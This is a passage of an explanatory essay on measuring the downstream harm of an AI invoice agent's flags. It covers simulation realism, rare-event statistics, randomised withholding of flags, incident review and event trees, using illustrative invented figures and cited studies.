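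For the invoice agent, the negative control could be a note in a log that no person or program reads. If payments are held more often in the branch with the note, and the difference is too large to be chance, something else must differ between the branches. With a 2% hold rate, two independent sets of 346 runs would differ by more than seven holds about one time in 20 by chance alone. A simulated clerk who ignored everything would also pass this check, so the evaluator should include an action known to provoke a response, such as a report of confirmed fraud.

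### What 346 flags might do

The agent in the earlier example raised about 346 flags on 10,000 invoices, of which about 47 were on real duplicates and 299 on legitimate bills. Suppose that the clerk clears half the flags before payment is due, and the other half lead to a held payment. Suppose also that 2% of unflagged invoices lead to a held payment anyway, and that a tenth of all holds last more than 30 days. All these inputs are invented. The number of holds attributable to the flags is

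$$346\times(0.50-0.02)\approx 166$$

and about 17 of them are long. If the runs are independent, chance alone gives 95% ranges of roughly 147 to 185 for the holds and 8 to 25 for the long ones.

If the clerk is equally likely to clear true and false flags, about 143 of the 166 holds delay legitimate bills, 14 of them for over 30 days, and the other 23 stop duplicates, as the company wanted. The agent found 47 duplicates, and a verifier would give it credit for all of them, but the company still pays about half because the clerk clears those flags.

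The 2% baseline may be too low, because flagged invoices tend to look odd anyway. If the clerk would have held 10% of them without any flag, the flags caused 138 holds rather than 166. Matched branches avoid this error because they compare the same invoice with and without the flag.

Here is how the result changes with the clerk's behaviour. In the last row, the clerk looks up the supplier's contract before deciding and holds 95% of the flagged duplicates and 10% of the flagged legitimate bills.

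| What the clerk does | Legitimate bills held because of flags | Held over 30 days | Duplicates stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 10% of flagged invoices | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds 50% | 143 | 14 | 23 |
| Holds 90% | 263 | 26 | 42 |
| Checks the contract first | 24 | 2 | 44 |

A more cautious clerk stops more duplicates but also delays more legitimate bills, and the ratio stays at about six bills delayed for every duplicate stopped. A clerk who can tell good bills from bad ones lowers that ratio. The agent is the same in every row, so a company could cut the long holds from 26 to two and still stop more duplicates by changing only its clerks' instructions.

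The table also assumes that a tenth of holds are long, regardless of how many there are. A clerk with 300 held invoices will probably take longer to clear each one than a clerk with 70, so the figure of 26 may be too low.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Language models are the obvious way to imitate the clerk, the purchasing manager and the supplier at scale. Recent tests suggest that the models predict people's average behavior better than they reproduce how much people differ.

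*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested models on nine published experiments in which people made business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually got the direction of an effect right but often missed the spread and the extremes of the human answers. Those models are now old, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and general-purpose models again tended to predict the average well and understate the variety. The extremes matter most for downstream harm, because a company whose typical clerk clears a flag within a day may still employ one who leaves flags for six weeks.

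More capable models will not necessarily solve this. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) found that larger models were better at simulating most survey answers and choices, but no better at matching people's aversion to risk, which is one of the traits that would make a clerk hold an invoice. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to today's best. But *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) also warns that frontier models often become "hyper-rational" in economic tests. A hyper-rational clerk would weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of a double payment, whereas a real clerk may hold the invoice because of what the auditors might say.

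*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how simulated people behave in conversation. In the study, 451 people played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same customer-service agent. About 15% of the people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index of resemblance to people that runs up to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The people were also playing roles, and none of them faced a real loss such as a missed payroll.

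These errors are hard to correct for because they bias the results in different directions. A simulated supplier who promptly sends complete proof of work will make holds look shorter than they are. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two large comparisons with real experiments in which models overestimated effect sizes. A simulated clerk with that fault would react too strongly to a flag, making holds look more frequent than they are.

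The evaluator's own choices add to the uncertainty. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), even a simple persona changed how much risk the models took. An evaluator who describes the clerk as "careful" or "relaxed" may therefore unintentionally choose a row of the table. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulated user can also reveal information too early or stop before the end without changing the agent's score. Someone has to read the conversations to notice these faults.

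Modeling a particular manager in detail doesn't help much either. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the person's answers and the model's was 0.20. Accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information.

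A simulator's good record on other decisions is also weak evidence about this one. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), simulated participants tended either to match a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. The evaluator therefore needs data on real clerks handling real flags. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of the same tasks to check the conclusions. If a company's clerks worked through 100 flagged test invoices and held 50, the 95% range for the share held would be about 40% to 60%, which would put the number of attributable holds between 131 and 201. That may be precise enough for most purposes, though clerks who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

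### When the harm is rare

Suppose that 300 simulated flags produce no suspensions. If each flag has a probability *p* of leading to one, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 346 flags a year, a 1% rate would still mean about three suspensions a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a similar limit for AI safety tests. When harm is too rare for the number of trials to detect,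 finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

The rule also depends on the runs being independent. Ten thousand runs with the same simulated manager can show precisely how often it suspends a supplier, but the extra runs provide no more information about the real manager.

Comparing two small rates takes far more data. Suppose that 0.30% of suppliers face suspension without a flag (*p*₁) and 0.45% with one (*p*₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with the flag and without it, is about

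$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 26{,}000$$

The two arms together need 52,000 cases. A company with 346 candidate flags a year would collect them in 150 years.

Matched branches need fewer runs, because a pair that ends the same way with and without the flag adds no noise to the comparison. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses matched runs to test agents that manage networks. It replays the same faults at each interface level it compares, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where damage occurred at one level but not the other. In the suspension example, if the flag never prevents a suspension and everything else in the two branches matches, about 5,300 pairs would give the same 80% chance of detection. Real pairs will match less closely, so more will be needed.

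An evaluator can also concentrate the runs where harm is likely. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model partway through its output and sample more from the beginnings that look most likely to end in a rare failure. They weight each sample so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. In the invoice example, the evaluator might split every simulated case that reaches a long hold into ten copies, count each copy as a tenth of a case, and continue from there. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead draws samples from a version of the model that fails more often, then gives the failures less weight. Both methods save computing time but don't make the simulated manager more realistic.

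### Withholding flags in live use

Instead of simulating people, a company can let the agent work normally and hide a random share of its flags. It can then measure how real clerks, managers and suppliers respond by comparing cases where the flag was shown with cases where it was hidden. Doctors have already tested an alert this way, and the result was disturbing.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied an alert that appeared when a doctor opened the file of a patient whose kidney function had suddenly worsened. The alert gave correct information and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Ethics boards classed the study as minimal risk and waived patients' consent because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Computers at six American hospitals randomly assigned 6,030 patients to an alert that was displayed or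 one that the system only recorded.

Overall, the alert made no clear difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with a visible alert had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of patients with a silent one. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with a visible alert died, compared with 8.6% of those with a silent one.

That difference is based on 92 deaths among 765 patients. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, and they describe the result as a hypothesis to test. Still, chance does not easily explain it, because the death rate in the silent group matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, and adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative increase in risk from 82% to 58% but did not eliminate it.

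The trial also shows why the list of events should include the final harm as well as the steps that might lead to it. Visible alerts led to slightly more orders for intravenous fluids and urine tests, but not to more consultations with kidney specialists. None of the responses Wilson and colleagues examined explained the deaths. An evaluator who counted only tests and consultations would have recorded a small cascade and no harm.

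An outside board checked the results four times during the trial, but it looked at all the hospitals together. A company that withholds flags should check small suppliers separately during its own trial, because an average over 400 firms could hide harm to ten of them.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although fewer patients' kidneys got worse. It also found more consultations and dialysis. Results seem to depend on whether a study was randomised. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies of these alerts reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested that the alerts did less good and sometimes did harm.

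For the invoice company, hiding half of one year's flags would be enough to measure holds. It would expect about 87 holds among the 173 flags shown and three or four among the 173 hidden. The company would pay about 11 duplicates that it would otherwise have stopped, costing it $1,100 if each is worth $100. About 72 legitimate bills would avoid a hold. The trial could not measure events as rare as suspensions, and the company would be testing on suppliers who have not agreed to take part.

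A live trial can also understate harm when the two groups affect each other. The flags shown to the clerk lengthen the queue, which also delays the invoices with hidden flags, so the gap between the groups shrinks. Wilson and colleagues had a related problem, because the same doctors treated both groups and could have learned from the visible alerts to watch for kidney injury in everyone. The company could instead turn all flags on or off for whole weeks chosen at random. This would keep the queues mostly separate but require a longer trial, because invoices from the same week tend to have similar delays.

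### Working back from incidents

Simulations and trials count only the events that someone thought to look for, but reviewing an incident can reveal others. At Kenwood High School, a pupil was handcuffed because the principal received an alert from the camera software but not its cancellation. A test of the software would probably not have included this sequence of events. Once investigators have found such a sequence, an evaluator can add it to the list of events and test how often it occurs.

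*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. To measure downstream harm, they would also need records from the responders. In the cleaning firm's case, they would need the clerk's emails, the manager's reasons and the firm's bank statements. The firm may not want to share its statements with a customer that has just suspended it.

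Incident reports can't show how often harm happens, because nobody knows how many harmless actions went unreported. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 24% of those 336 involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how records entered the registry, which includes many research demonstrations, and not the risk of using an agent. Drug regulators have the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they tell companies in their guidance not to use voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is.

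Downstream harm is especially likely to go unreported. The owner of the cleaning firm may know that a customer stopped paying but not that an AI agent flagged the invoice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage, both for reconstructing single events and for finding patterns across many.

### Combining the evidence in an event tree

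Engineers who assess nuclear plants face a similar mixture of evidence, with plenty of data on small faults and almost none on disasters. They use event trees, which start from one initiating event and branch wherever a safeguard or a person may respond in different ways, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. A fault tree works backward from a harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Probabilistic risk assessment uses both to estimate how often each kind of accident will occur.

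For the invoice agent, the evaluator could draw one tree with the flag and one without it. The first two rows below use the earlier inputs, and the 5% is also invented.

| Branch | With flag | Without flag | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legitimate bill is held | 50% | 2% | Random withholding |
| The hold lasts over 30 days | 10% | 10% | Payment records |
| The supplier then misses a payroll | 5% | 5% | Survey of suppliers |
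| All three happen | 0.25% | 0.01% | |

The difference is 0.24%, so 299 flags on legitimate bills would cause about 0.7 missed payrolls a year. No simulation or trial of a practical size could have measured such a small number directly. The tree makes an estimate possible by combining sources, each used for the part it measures best. Incident reviews supply branches that nobody would otherwise have drawn.

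The estimate is much less certain than it looks. If each of the three probabilities could be half or double its stated value, the estimate could be eight times too high or too low, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one missed payroll in 11 years to nearly six a year. Once a live trial has accurately measured the share of bills held, the estimate could still be off by up to a factor of four. The evaluator should therefore work next on the survey and the payment records rather than on more runs of the agent.

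If the survey covers suppliers of every size, the 5% may be too low, because small firms may be more likely both to wait over 30 days and to miss a payroll afterwards.

Several groups are adapting these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a workbook for tracing chains of events forwards and backwards and documenting the reasoning behind each estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the subject, cautions that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic risk scenarios as well as the numbers. An invoice office is easier to assess because an evaluator can follow a flag from desk to desk and see most of the branches.

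Drawing a tree requires little beyond staff time, but the tree leaves out any route that nobody has noticed. It also treats the probabilities as fixed. If the agent's developer doubles the number of flags and the clerk's queue grows, a tree built from this year's records will underestimate next year's missed payrolls.
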